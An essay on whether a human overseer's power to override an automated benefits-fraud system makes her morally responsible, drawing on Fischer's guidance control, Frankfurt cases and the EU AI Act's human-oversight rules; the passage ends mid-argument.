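# Human-oversight laws and the kind of control that responsibility requires

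## Two kinds of control, and the position of an overseer

Human oversight means that a person monitors an automated system in use and can intervene in particular decisions. Several laws on artificial intelligence now require it, including Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. Part of their appeal is the idea that a person who can stop a machine will also answer for what it does. Many philosophers of responsibility would dispute this idea, because they distinguish the power to change what happens from actually guiding it, and hold that responsibility depends on guiding it.

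Suppose a caseworker in a benefits office sees claims that a computer system has flagged for signs of fraud. For each one, she can click "accept", which suspends the payment, or "override", which releases it. One morning the system wrongly flags a claim because it has merged the records of two people who share a name and a birthday, so the claimant appears to have wages she never earned. The caseworker clicks "accept", and the claimant can't pay her rent. Does having a working override button make the caseworker responsible for the wrong flag she let through?

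She may have read the file, noticed the second employer and done nothing about it. Or she may have had forty flags to clear before lunch and stopped reading around the tenth. In both cases she had the same override power, meaning the ability to disregard, reverse or stop an automated output, whether or not she could tell when to use it. Yet the two cases seem to call for different verdicts, and the difference has to come from something other than override power.

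"Responsible" here means morally responsible, and philosophers disagree about what that means. John Martin Fischer, the philosopher behind much of the work on control and responsibility, describes three views in *Precis of My Way* (2010). On the first, a responsible person is a fitting target for attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. On the second, she is a fitting subject of moral judgments, and on the third, others may legitimately ask her to explain herself. Fischer doesn't choose among these views, and he thinks his conditions for responsibility suit any of them. Legal liability is a separate matter. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) points out that strict liability can attach to someone with fairly simple causal control over an event, while criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge, intention, capacity and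 opportunity.

### Whether she could have done otherwise

The simplest argument for blaming the caseworker is that she could have clicked the other button. This argument draws on the Principle of Alternative Possibilities, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) gives as the claim that a person is morally responsible for what she does only if she can do otherwise. The principle makes an alternative necessary for responsibility, but it doesn't imply that having one is enough. So even if the principle is true, the fact that the caseworker could have clicked the other button doesn't establish that she is to blame.

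In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that a person can be responsible without having had an alternative. In the thought experiments now called Frankfurt cases, an agent acts on his own, but an unused device would have prevented him from doing otherwise. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's retelling of his example, a man called Black wants Jones to shoot Smith and has arranged to manipulate Jones if he wavers. Jones shoots Smith without wavering, so Black never intervenes.

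Fischer (2012), in *The Irrelevance of Counterfactual Intervention*, moves the story to a polling booth. Black is now a loyal Democrat who has secretly put a chip in Jones's brain that lets a computer monitor him. If Jones showed any inclination to vote for anyone except Obama, the computer would make him decide on Obama and vote accordingly. But Jones decides on Obama by himself, so the computer only monitors him.

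Jones could not have voted or even decided differently, yet he seems responsible for his vote. Frankfurt's explanation is that Jones would have done the same thing for the same reasons without the chip. It would be odd to excuse someone because of a fact that played no part in why they acted.

The same thing can happen in the benefits office. Suppose a faulty overnight update has made both buttons register as "accept". The caseworker reads the file, decides that the flag is right and clicks "accept", unaware that the other button would have done the same. It's hard to see why the fault should excuse her, since it had nothing to do with her decision.

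Fischer limits this lesson. In his view, a fact that is irrelevant to the causal explanation of an action is also irrelevant to whether the agent is responsible to any degree for anything, but it may still affect how much blame he deserves and for what. A man who breaks a promise for personal gain is more to blame if he knows that this is wrong, even though the knowledge did not influence his action. The limit matters for overseers because finding that an overseer is responsible for something is much weaker than finding that she is responsible for the suspended payment.

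Some critics of these cases say that Jones still has a small alternative, since he could at least start leaning towards Romney before the computer reacts. Fischer answers that this "flicker" of freedom is too slight to make Jones responsible. He doubts that the mere possibility of something different happening, perhaps by accident, could give a person control that he would otherwise lack. Other critics, the "new dispositionalists", say that Jones is able to vote for Romney all along. They judge what someone is able to do by how the basis of the ability would work without interference, and they count Black's chip as interference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the debate continues with no clear winner.

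Susan Wolf accepts half of Frankfurt's lesson. She thinks that praise doesn't require the ability to do otherwise but blame does, because it would be unreasonable to blame someone who couldn't act as reason required. People usually ask about an overseer's responsibility after something has gone wrong, so this difference between praise and blame would matter a good deal in practice.

### Guidance control, part by part

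If alternatives don't ground responsibility, something else must, and Fischer's candidate is guidance control. In *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, Fischer (1997) imagines himself driving, signalling, and turning the wheel to steer right. He then imagines the same drive with a hidden fault in the steering that would have made the car veer right if he had tried to turn any other way. He doesn't try, so the fault never comes into play, and he steers exactly as he did in the sound car. He has guidance control in both cases, whereas a driver who jerked the wheel because of a sneeze would not.

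Formally, an agent has guidance control of an action when the action results from the agent's own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism.

A mechanism is the process that actually leads to what an agent does or fails to do, such as deliberation, habit or reflex. Fischer says he means little more by "mechanism" than "way". He assesses the mechanism rather than the whole person because of the Frankfurt cases. Jones, with a chip in his head, would not respond to any reason to vote for Romney, because the computer would intervene. But the ordinary deliberation that led to his vote would have responded if nothing had interfered. So to apply the test, we hold fixed the process that actually ran and consider what it would have produced given other reasons.

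If the caseworker clicked "accept" out of habit, we therefore have to examine that habit. She would have caught the merged records if she had sat down with the file, but she would then have been using a different mechanism.

Fischer concedes that he has no explicit criterion for telling one mechanism from another, and relies on there being clear cases. In office work, many cases are unclear. A caseworker who skims, and slows down when something looks odd, may be using one mechanism or two. Skimming will look fairly unresponsive if it counts as a mechanism by itself, but the combination of skimming and slowing down may be quite responsive. A good deal of disagreement about particular overseers could depend on whether we count one mechanism or two.

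Receptivity is the mechanism's capacity to recognise the reasons there are, in an understandable pattern. *A Problem for Guidance Control* (Todd and Tognazzini 2008) explains the requirement with a concert ticket. Suppose you buy a seat at the Los Angeles Philharmonic for $50. Your mechanism is receptive only if there are possible situations in which it operates and you recognise a sufficient reason not to buy, such as a price of $5 million. One such situation isn't enough, because if you would refuse to pay $5 million but see nothing wrong with $6 million, your grasp of reasons is so strange that we should doubt your responsibility for buying the ticket at all. The reasons you recognise across these situations must form an understandable pattern, and some of them must be moral. Likewise, a caseworker who can see that a flag is wrong when it rests on a namesake's wages should also be able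 to see it when the flag rests on a namesake's pension.

Reactivity is the mechanism's capacity to turn recognised reasons into action, and the standard here is far lower. The mechanism is reactive enough if there is one possible scenario in which the same kind of mechanism operates, the agent recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise, and she does otherwise for that reason. Suppose the caseworker sees that a flag is wrong but accepts it because overriding it means paperwork. Her mechanism is reactive enough if it would have led her to override the flag, despite the paperwork, because a claimant was about to be evicted. The standard is deliberately low, because a theory that required a response to every sufficient reason would excuse everyone who acts from weakness of will.

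Fischer and his co-author Mark Ravizza defend requiring only a single scenario by claiming that reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any. Many commentators find this implausible, and Fischer has said that he could give up the claim and keep his main conclusions. A mechanism with this weak reactivity and the regular kind of receptivity is "moderately reasons-responsive".

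The mechanism must also be the agent's own. Hypnosis or secret stimulation of the brain could, in principle, install a process that responds to reasons perfectly well, and few would hold the victim responsible for what it produced. Hence the ownership condition, which requires the agent to have taken responsibility for the mechanism. Cyr, in *Is Semicompatibilism Unstable?*, sets out its three parts:

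- The agent sees herself as someone whose actions have effects in the world.
- She accepts that she is a fair target of attitudes such as resentment and gratitude for how she exercises her agency in certain contexts.
- Her evidence supports this view of herself in an appropriate way.

An overseer's working conditions can undermine ownership. Suppose managers have told the caseworker that the system decides and that her click is for the record. She may then believe that her clicks have no effect. If a supervisor has also reversed every override she ever made, her evidence supports that belief.

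The account so far covers only her click. The unpaid rent is a consequence of the click, and for consequences Fischer also requires that the process leading from the bodily movement to the outcome be sensitive to the movement. Roughly, a different movement would have led to a different outcome, provided that the same kind of process ran and no new event intervened to cause the original outcome. If the payment stops as soon as the system raises the flag, and her click only adds a line to a log, this requirement is not met, however carefully she read the file. Responsibility also has a knowledge condition, separate from control. A caseworker might guide her click and still have an excuse because she had no way of knowing what was wrong.

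The account has a known problem that is likely to affect overseers. Todd and Tognazzini describe a man called Tony who slaps you to amuse a friend. Tony recognises anyone else's pain as a reason against slapping them, but inexplicably cannot recognise yours. Receptivity doesn't have to be perfect, so his mechanism seems to pass, and the theory makes him responsible for slapping you. That looks wrong, because he could not have seen the reason against it. If we say instead that such an odd gap disqualifies the mechanism, then he isn't responsible for slapping Jessica either, which also looks wrong, because he does recognise her pain as a reason against it.

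Of the repairs that Todd and Tognazzini consider, the most useful for human oversight also requires that the agent be able to recognise the reason that actually counts against what she is doing. A caseworker may be very good at spotting typing errors and outdated addresses but have nothing on her screen that would let her discover that the system has merged two people's records. Under this requirement, her general competence doesn't make her responsible for accepting the system's flag, because she couldn't have recognised what was wrong with it.

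Some philosophers reject the whole framework because they think that responsibility always requires alternatives and that guidance control is therefore never enough. Sceptics about responsibility also reject it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Compatibilism* sets out Derk Pereboom's argument, which starts with an agent controlled by brain manipulators and moves by small steps to one determined by ordinary causes. Pereboom finds no relevant difference along the way and concludes that neither agent is responsible.

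### The instructor's seat

Regulative control is the power to guide events one way and to guide them another way instead. The driver of the working car has it, since he steers right and could have steered left. The driver of the car with the hidden fault lacks it because, in Fischer's phrasing, he controls the car but doesn't have control over it.

Fischer notes that a second person could take the place of the hidden fault. In a driving-school car with dual controls, a learner steers to the right. The instructor lets her, but he could have taken over and sent the car to the right if she had shown any inclination to go elsewhere. Like the driver with the faulty steering, the learner has guidance control without regulative control.

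Fischer's example is about the learner, but oversight laws put a person in the instructor's position. In the benefits office, the system steers by scoring the claims and picking out the ones to flag. The caseworker, like the instructor, does not steer but can take over. Her purpose is different, though, because she is there to change course when the system gets it wrong, while Fischer's instructor is there to keep the car on the course it is already taking.

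On the strict definition, regulative control is a power to guide in either of two ways, and guiding means acting from one's own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism. Nobody can therefore have regulative control without guidance control. If an overseer isn't setting the direction and has only the ability to change it, she has less than regulative control.

A driving instructor who watches the road would brake for a child but not for a plastic bag, so her foot on the pedal would be a way of guiding the car. If she is absorbed in her phone, her pedals work just as well, and a twitch of her leg would stop the car, but nothing that happens on the road affects whether she presses them. She then has override power. "Regulative control without guidance control" describes her fairly only if we use "regulative control" loosely, to mean override power alone.

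Cyr reports a distinction from the philosopher John Maier between having a general ability and having the option to use it now. Rachel speaks Mandarin, but while her mouth is numb with novocaine, speaking it is not an option for her. This distinction helps answer the objection that the distracted instructor still has the power to guide the car because he knows how to drive. Similarly, a caseworker's training might give her the general ability to untangle two merged records, but she may not have the option when a flag gives her ninety seconds and she has no access to the tax file.

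Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven base their account of "meaningful human control" over autonomous systems on guidance control. They also deny that being "in the loop" is enough. One of their examples is an operator whose only task is to press a button by reflex when a light comes on. In their view, someone who acts intentionally and makes a real difference to the result may also lack meaningful control, if they lack the psychological capacity to respond well in the circumstances or can't understand what the system is capable of.

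The caseworker who stopped reading around the tenth flag resembles the operator with the light. Her colleague, who reads every file and has what she needs to spot a mistake, is much more like the instructor watching the road. But even the colleague's responsibility is puzzling, because letting a flag stand can look more like an omission than an act, and philosophers have found responsibility for omissions harder to explain than responsibility for acts.

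## What oversight laws require

The benefits office's software would very likely count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke benefits, as well as uses in hiring, education and credit scoring. AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, can also be high-risk. Article 14 sets out what human oversight of high-risk systems must involve. It mainly binds the provider, the body that develops a system and places it on the market. Article 26 adds duties for the deployer, the body that uses the system professionally, in this case the benefits office.

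### The text of Article 14

The current wording, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, first requires providers to design and build high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The article doesn't define "effectively".

Its second paragraph requires oversight to aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The aim covers intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and it matters most where risks remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Nothing in the paragraph is about making someone answerable for the result, even though that is part of the appeal of oversight laws. Oversight can reduce risks without making anyone answerable. If the caseworker caught wrong flags by following a rule of thumb she didn't understand, claimants would be safer, but it would still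 be unclear whether she was guiding anything.

The third paragraph requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build a measure into the system, such as a screen that shows which records a flag is based on. It can also specify a measure for the deployer to carry out, such as a second review before the office suspends a large payment. The provider identifies the measures in both cases, although the office knows far more about its own caseload and staffing.

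The fourth paragraph lists five things that the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table sorts these and the deployer's main duty under Article 26 by the part of control each serves.

| Provision | What overseers must be able to do, or must have | Part of control |
|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions | Understanding and noticing |
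| 14(4)(b) | Stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output | Noticing |
| 14(4)(c) | Interpret the output correctly | Understanding |
| 14(4)(d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse an output | Override power |
| 14(4)(e) | Intervene in the system's operation, or bring it to a safe stop | Override power |
| 26(2) | Competence, training, authority and support | Authority, and some of the means of noticing |

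Points (d) and (e) amount to override power. Points (a) to (c) concern receptivity, because someone who can't interpret a flag can't see why it might be wrong. Overseers who really had all five abilities would be fairly close to being able to exercise guidance control.

Point (b) requires only that overseers can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated output more than its accuracy warrants. An overseer can be aware of this tendency and still rely too much on the output. Whether knowing about automation bias does much to reduce it is an empirical question.

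In its non-binding guide to Article 14, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), interprets point (b) to mean that overseers should be made aware that final responsibility for a prediction or decision lies with the people who interact with the system. Point (b) itself mentions overreliance but not responsibility. Elsewhere in the guide, AESIA places final responsibility with people at the provider and at the organisation using the system. Telling the caseworker in training that she is responsible might help to meet Fischer's ownership condition, if her working conditions give her good reason to believe it, but it wouldn't help her notice that the system had merged two people's records.

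Points (d) and (e) also differ in scale, since under (d) the caseworker releases one claimant's payment, while under (e) someone halts the whole system. The qualification "as appropriate and proportionate" probably lets an office give the first power to caseworkers and the second to a manager. The stop must also leave the system in a safe state, and what counts as safe depends on the system. A stop that freezes all flagged payments isn't safe for a claimant with rent due.

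The fifth paragraph covers remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a face out of camera footage and matches it to a name. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Only this paragraph of Article 14 requires people to actually carry out a check. Police and border forces are the most obvious users of such systems, but the two-person rule doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

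### What the deployer must add

The second paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". A provider can supply an override button, but the deployer has to keep managers from reprimanding the people who press it. The 2026 amendments to the Act did not change the sentence in Article 26 on assigning oversight, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows.

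The amendments did soften a more general duty. Article 4 originally required all providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had enough "AI literacy", meaning the knowledge to make informed decisions about AI. According to the recitals of the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), providers and deployers now need only take measures to support the development of that literacy. Article 26 still requires an office with a high-risk system to give its overseers the necessary training.

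Article 26 doesn't mention time or caseload. One could argue that a caseworker with forty flags to clear in a morning lacks the necessary support, since training is of little use without time to open the files. The office could reply that the third paragraph preserves its freedom to organise its own resources when it implements the provider's oversight measures. Both readings seem possible, and the choice between them matters a great deal for a caseworker who doesn't have time to read every file.

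Deployers also have duties that concern the system more than the overseer. They must monitor the system's operation, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk of the kind the Act defines, and report serious incidents. They must keep any system logs they control for at least six months.

### Ability and exercise

Article 14(4) requires that overseers be "enabled" to exercise the five abilities, not that they exercise them. Suppose the provider has built a clear screen that shows where every flag came from, and the office has trained the caseworker and told her that she may override whatever she likes, but she never opens a file. The provider has still done its part on the five abilities, and the office appears to have met Article 26(2) as well.

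The Act could require more in one indirect way. Deployers must take measures to ensure that they use a system as the provider's instructions direct. If the instructions tell caseworkers to check the claimant's wage records before accepting a flag, an office that lets them skip the check may be in breach. This applies only if the provider has written such an instruction, and a provider may hesitate to write one that makes the product slower and more expensive to use.

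A regulator could also argue from the word "effectively" in the first paragraph that people who miss almost every error a system makes don't oversee it effectively. That reading is sensible, but the requirement is that people *can* oversee the system, and neither article sets a share of errors that they must catch.

Neither article requires anyone to measure how well overseers perform. If the logs record the caseworker's clicks, the office could count her overrides, but that count wouldn't show how many wrong flags she accepted. To learn that, the office would have to find out which flags were wrong, for instance by having someone else investigate a sample of the claims where she accepted the flag.

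AESIA describes a more direct method called "forced error". The provider adds a mode that deliberately produces some wrong outputs, and the deployer records whether its staff notice them. In AESIA's example, a system for granting aid proposes an amount that doesn't fit a family's income and needs, and the official has to spot the mistake and enter the right amount. The method is optional, and AESIA would confine it to test environments because a planted error in live use could lead to a real one. That precaution is reasonable, but it means the method measures people who may well know they are being tested. The caseworker might do very well on the test and still stop reading by the tenth flag during ordinary work.

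The position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options ranging from simple checklists to costly empirical studies of how well oversight works. The benefits office could pass a checklist by showing a training certificate and a working button, but still fail an empirical study in which researchers counted the wrong flags its staff let through. Article 14 doesn't settle which kind of test an authority should use.

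### The timetable and the missing standard

None of these duties applies yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them shortly before that date. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including the benefits office's, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

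The same timeline wrongly dates the amendment's adoption to 29 May 2026. Parliament didn't hold its final vote until June, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) press release. The regulation is dated 8 July and appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. The amendment also removed machinery from the Act's direct scope. The Commission can instead add requirements for high-risk AI under the machinery regulation, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

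Lawmakers gave late technical standards as one reason for the delay. A harmonised standard translates a legal requirement into technical terms, and a provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the law. The Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023, and the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

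The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is among the unfinished ones. The German standards institute, DIN, published the draft as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. The European standards bodies may not spend long on revisions, because CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced an exceptional measure for AI standards that lets them skip the final vote if the consultation goes well and leave any comments for the next version.

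The draft's table of contents is more specific than Article 14. DIN lists separate clauses on how quickly an overseer must react, on overload, on situations where real-time intervention isn't technically feasible, and on "Testing for automation bias". If the final standard makes such tests mandatory, it would come closer than the Act to requiring that someone measure what overseers do. However, DIN describes the document as primarily for organisations that place systems on the market or put them into service. A provider's tests would probably show how trial users respond to the software, but might reveal little about an office with too few staff.

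The European Commission plans guidelines on the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include human oversight, but has not yet issued them. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) deal with which systems count as high-risk. Neither set will be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Decisions "based solely" on automated processing

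Until the AI Act's rules apply, the main EU provision that covers the benefits office is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right, with several exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Suspending someone's benefits would have such effects.

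The restriction no longer applies once a human takes part in the decision. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) points out that even a nominal human role is enough under the letter of such laws, which gives organisations an incentive to employ people as rubber stamps.

Regulators have tried to close this gap through guidance. Green quotes the EU's data protection authorities, who said in 2018 that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The UK's Information Commissioner's Office does not count rubber-stamping as oversight either. Both expect reviewers to have the competence and authority to override the system, and to weigh its output against all other available information. They also warn that if reviewers agree with a system too often, its decisions may count as solely automated.

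How often a caseworker agrees with the system is easy to count, but it is a poor test of oversight by itself. Suppose that 5 of 100 flags are wrong. A caseworker who overrides exactly those five agrees with the system 95% of the time, and so does one who overrides five at random. The second caseworker has about a three in four chance of missing all five errors.

In an April 2023 case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated on suspicion of fraud, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal looked more closely at what reviewers had done. Uber said its staff had been involved in the decisions. The court held that Uber had not shown this involvement was more than symbolic, and it treated the deactivations as solely automated. This approach is demanding because the company must prove what its reviewers contributed, and a record of their clicks would do little to prove that.

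In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision, provided the lender draws strongly on the score, as *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) notes. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates scores lenders use when they decide on loans. If the benefits office suspended nearly every claim that its system flagged, a court might reason in the same way and treat the flag as the decision, regardless of who clicked "accept".

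Some newer laws outside the EU put the test for human involvement into the legal text. Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The Act doesn't otherwise define "meaningful", though ministers can specify by regulation what does and doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

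California's privacy regulator set more detailed requirements in the rules on automated decision-making that it finalised in 2025. A business can claim human involvement only if its reviewer knows how to interpret the system's output, has the authority to change the decision, and reviews and analyses the output along with any other relevant information. A reviewer who could analyse the output but never does wouldn't count, so on this point the Californian wording is stricter than Article 14(4). The only consequence of falling short, however, is that the business has to follow the rules for automated decisions.

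Under the GDPR, the UK act and the Californian rules, real human involvement takes a decision outside the rules on automated decisions. The AI Act has no equivalent exemption. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk, and high-risk systems must have human oversight to comply. So the benefits office can't avoid the AI Act by employing a caseworker, though it may avoid Article 22 of the GDPR if her involvement is real.

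### Taking part in a decision and correcting it from outside

Baum and Laux trace the contrast between Article 22 and Article 14 to a person's role in causing the output. On their account, a person takes part in a decision, or is "in the loop", if the process can't produce an effective output without her contribution. She corrects a decision from outside, or is "on the loop", if the process produces its output by default but she can step in to prevent or change it. They compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch.

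We can tell which role the caseworker has by asking what would happen if she went home ill. She is a gate if flagged claimants would keep receiving their money until somebody clicked "accept", and a switch if the system would suspend the payments after an hour unless somebody clicked "override". Her screen might look the same in both cases. Baum and Laux find the same distinction in a well-known scale of automation, where at level five the computer acts if a human approves, and at level six it gives the human a limited time to veto. They think the human's role changes in kind between these levels, although they are only one step apart on the scale.

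Baum and Laux think Article 22 is most naturally read as requiring a gate, which a person can satisfy by clicking "approve" all day without judging anything. Article 14 calls for a switch and someone who can use it. They define a human overseer as a person who is systematically prepared and in a position to monitor consciously, and to intervene when necessary, so as to reduce the risks from AI substantially. A caseworker who approves every flag unread is therefore not overseeing the decisions, despite taking part in each one. Baum and Laux conclude that a well-implemented switch may protect people better than the gate that Article 22 seems to require.

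The text of Article 14 is less tidy. The two-person check for biometric matches is a gate, because the deployer can't act until both people have confirmed the match. Point (b), on automation bias, specifically mentions systems that offer recommendations for decisions people make. Baum and Laux don't claim to interpret the Act's own terms. They allow that one person can hold both roles, but warn that this invites automation bias and conflicts of interest, since a person who has to keep a process moving may lose the distance needed to criticise it.

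AESIA, by contrast, generally recommends that a person validate each action in high-risk uses, and in its aid-granting example an official confirms every amount. It worries that later correction may come too late to undo the harm. The disagreement is partly verbal, because AESIA uses "on the loop" for correction after the event, while Baum and Laux also include a live veto. But the choice also has a practical effect. If nobody attends to a proposed suspension, the claimant's payments continue under a gate but stop under a switch. An office that wants to protect claimants from neglect therefore has a good reason to prefer the gate, even if a caseworker who must approve or reject hundreds of actions a week may find it harder to think about each one.

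The choice between a gate and a switch also affects whether a careless caseworker's fault is an act or an omission. At a gate she wrongly accepts a bad flag, whereas with a switch the payment stops automatically because she fails to intervene.

### Green's survey

Green studied how policies around the world describe the human's role in government decisions that involve algorithms. He searched for recent laws and bills, read academic and news coverage, and went through material from the vendors and managers of the controversial risk-assessment tools that US courts and a child-welfare agency in Pennsylvania use. Of the documents he reviewed, 41 gave an official mandate or guidance on human oversight: 23 laws or bills, eight official guidance documents, and ten documents about the risk-assessment tools. He sorted these 41 into three groups by their central principle.

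Twenty, all of them laws or bills, restrict decisions made by "solely" automated means, and many follow the GDPR. Twelve explicitly give people a right to have a human review an automated decision. Green objects that this puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom won't know the right exists or have the means to use it.

Fourteen of the documents emphasise human discretion, including all ten about risk tools. One is Canada's directive on automated decisions, which requires a human to make the final decision when the likely impact is high. Another is *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion.

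The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human input. According to Green, none of them defines the term precisely, but they suggest that overseers must understand how the algorithm works, consider all the relevant information without depending on its advice, and be able to disagree with it. California's definition has nearly the same three parts, so his complaint about missing definitions is now somewhat out of date.

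Green's survey is useful for seeing which approaches policymakers take, but these counts don't measure how common each approach is worldwide. He didn't draw a random sample, and most of the documents in the middle group are about American risk tools. The survey also came out before lawmakers agreed on the final AI Act, though it covers the Commission's 2021 proposal.

Green alleges two flaws in these policies. The first is that people can't do the oversight the policies require. In his reading, the great majority of studies show that people are bad at judging the quality of algorithmic outputs and at deciding when to override them. If he is right, a law could give overseers every legal power and still protect very few claimants.

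The second alleged flaw is that the policies make bad systems look acceptable. Officials and the public feel safe because a human is watching, and blame for any harm moves from the agency leaders and vendors who chose the system to the frontline staff who operate it. Green would instead require agencies to justify an algorithm, and any human oversight of it, before using it.

*Loomis* is one of Green's main examples. The court relied on the judge's discretion to address its worries about errors in COMPAS and about due process. It upheld the sentence partly because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because risk scores can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and there is no reason to use them if they may only inform sentences that judges would have reached anyway. A defender of the court could answer that a score might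 properly tip a few close cases without determining any of them. This is coherent, but it depends on judges being able to give the score only a little weight, and Green doubts that they can.

He presents the second flaw as a consequence of the first, but part of it doesn't depend on the first. He says that even reliable oversight would tend to reduce the accountability of those who decided to adopt the system. The first flaw is a broad empirical claim that covers judges using risk scores, police officers using face matches and caseworkers using fraud flags, and the evidence may well differ between groups. The second concerns both who gets blamed and who deserves blame. An agency head may deserve blame for buying a bad system even if the caseworker also deserves some for accepting its flag.

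## Whether an unused power to intervene makes the overseer responsible

The caseworker's share of the blame depends on what she controlled when she let the wrong flag stand. If flagged payments stop unless she clicks "override", she has failed to act rather than done something to the claimant. She could have stopped the suspension and didn't, but that may not be enough to make her responsible for it.

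This reasoning is more attractive for omissions than for actions. We don't normally blame people for failing to do what they couldn't have done, so it seems to matter a great deal whether the button worked. As with actions, though, what is necessary for responsibility may not be sufficient for it. The argument that a working button isn't sufficient has five steps:

1. An overseer who lets an output stand omits to override it.
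2. She is directly responsible for the result of an omission only if she had guidance control of the omission.
3. She had guidance control of it only if what she did instead came from her own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism, and the result was sensitive to what she did.
4. A working override button makes the result sensitive to what she does, but it doesn't make her mechanism responsive to reasons.
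5. So a working override button isn't enough to make her directly responsible for the result.

The word "directly" leaves open the possibility that she is responsible because of an earlier choice, such as choosing to stop reading files. Philosophers who think that responsibility for omissions depends on ability will want to dispute the second step. The third step comes from Fischer and Ravizza.

### What it takes to guide an omission

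A theory that assesses the mechanism behind what someone did has trouble with omissions, because it's unclear what mechanism leads to something not happening. Fischer addresses this by looking at what the agent did instead. If John keeps walking along a beach when he could have dived in to save a child, the mechanism behind his failure to dive is whatever led him to keep walking. If the caseworker leaves a flag alone and opens the next one, we examine whatever led her to do that.

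*Responsibility for Omissions* (Fischer and Ravizza, 2012), the online edition of a chapter from their 1998 book, uses guidance control to extend their account from actions and consequences to omissions. Some omissions consist only in not moving one's body in a certain way, such as not raising a hand. The agent has guidance control of these if the mechanism is her own and moderately reasons-responsive. Failing to save a child is more complex, because success would also depend on what is in the water. For such omissions Fischer adds a second stage, as he does for consequences, at which the outcome must be sensitive to how the agent moves.

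Two cases that Fischer calls No-Sharks and Sharks illustrate the second stage. In both, John sees a child struggling in the water, believes that he could save the child with very little effort, can't be bothered, and walks on. The child drowns. John could have saved the child in No-Sharks, but in Sharks, a patrol of sharks between him and the child would have eaten him if he had jumped in.

Most philosophers who discuss these cases think that John is responsible for not saving the child in No-Sharks but not in Sharks. In Sharks, he is still responsible for deciding not to help and for not trying. John is the same in both cases, so the first stage can't explain the difference. The second stage can, because only in No-Sharks would diving in have saved the child.

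A working override button is the caseworker's equivalent of clear water, because the payment continues if she clicks it. But suppose John had been asleep on the sand, through no fault of his own, while the child drowned in clear water. He wouldn't be responsible for the death, because nothing that happened in the sea could have affected what he did. We would have to examine John, rather than the water, to find this out.

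### Four versions of the caseworker

In each of the following versions the flag is wrong, the caseworker doesn't override it, and the claimant loses her payment.

Suppose a technician has accidentally disconnected the button for releasing the payment. The caseworker notices that the wages belong to someone else, but she can't face the paperwork and moves on without ever learning that the button didn't work. Her case has the same structure as Sharks. She is responsible for not trying to release the payment, but not for its suspension, which she couldn't have prevented.

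Fischer (1986), in *Responsibility and Failure*, discusses a man called Smith who sees a mugging from his window and decides that phoning the police would be too much trouble. He doesn't know that someone has cut his phone line. Fischer thinks Smith is responsible for not dialling but not for failing to reach the police, and that he deserves as much blame as a man with a working phone who made the same choice.

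Fischer says the same of two equally reckless drunk drivers who run a stop sign, only one of whom hits a pedestrian. He thinks that ideally both would pay equally into a fund for the victim. If he is right, a manager who discovers that the button didn't work has no reason to treat this caseworker more leniently than a colleague who did the same with a working button.

Now suppose that the button works and the error is plain. The employer's address is in a city where the claimant has never lived, and the caseworker notices this but leaves the flag in place because an override means filling in a form. The payment would have continued if she had clicked the button, so the outcome depends on what she does. Her mechanism also responds to reasons, since she saw the reason to override and would have acted on a stronger one. Provided that the mechanism is her own, she is responsible for the suspension.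 The argument from the button gives the right answer here only because she saw the mistake.

In the third version, the button works, but nothing she can see reveals the error. Her screen shows only a total for the claimant's wages, without the records behind it, and the total looks ordinary. She reads everything on it carefully. She could have released the payment by clicking, and might have done so if she had been overriding flags at random, but she had no reason to override this one.

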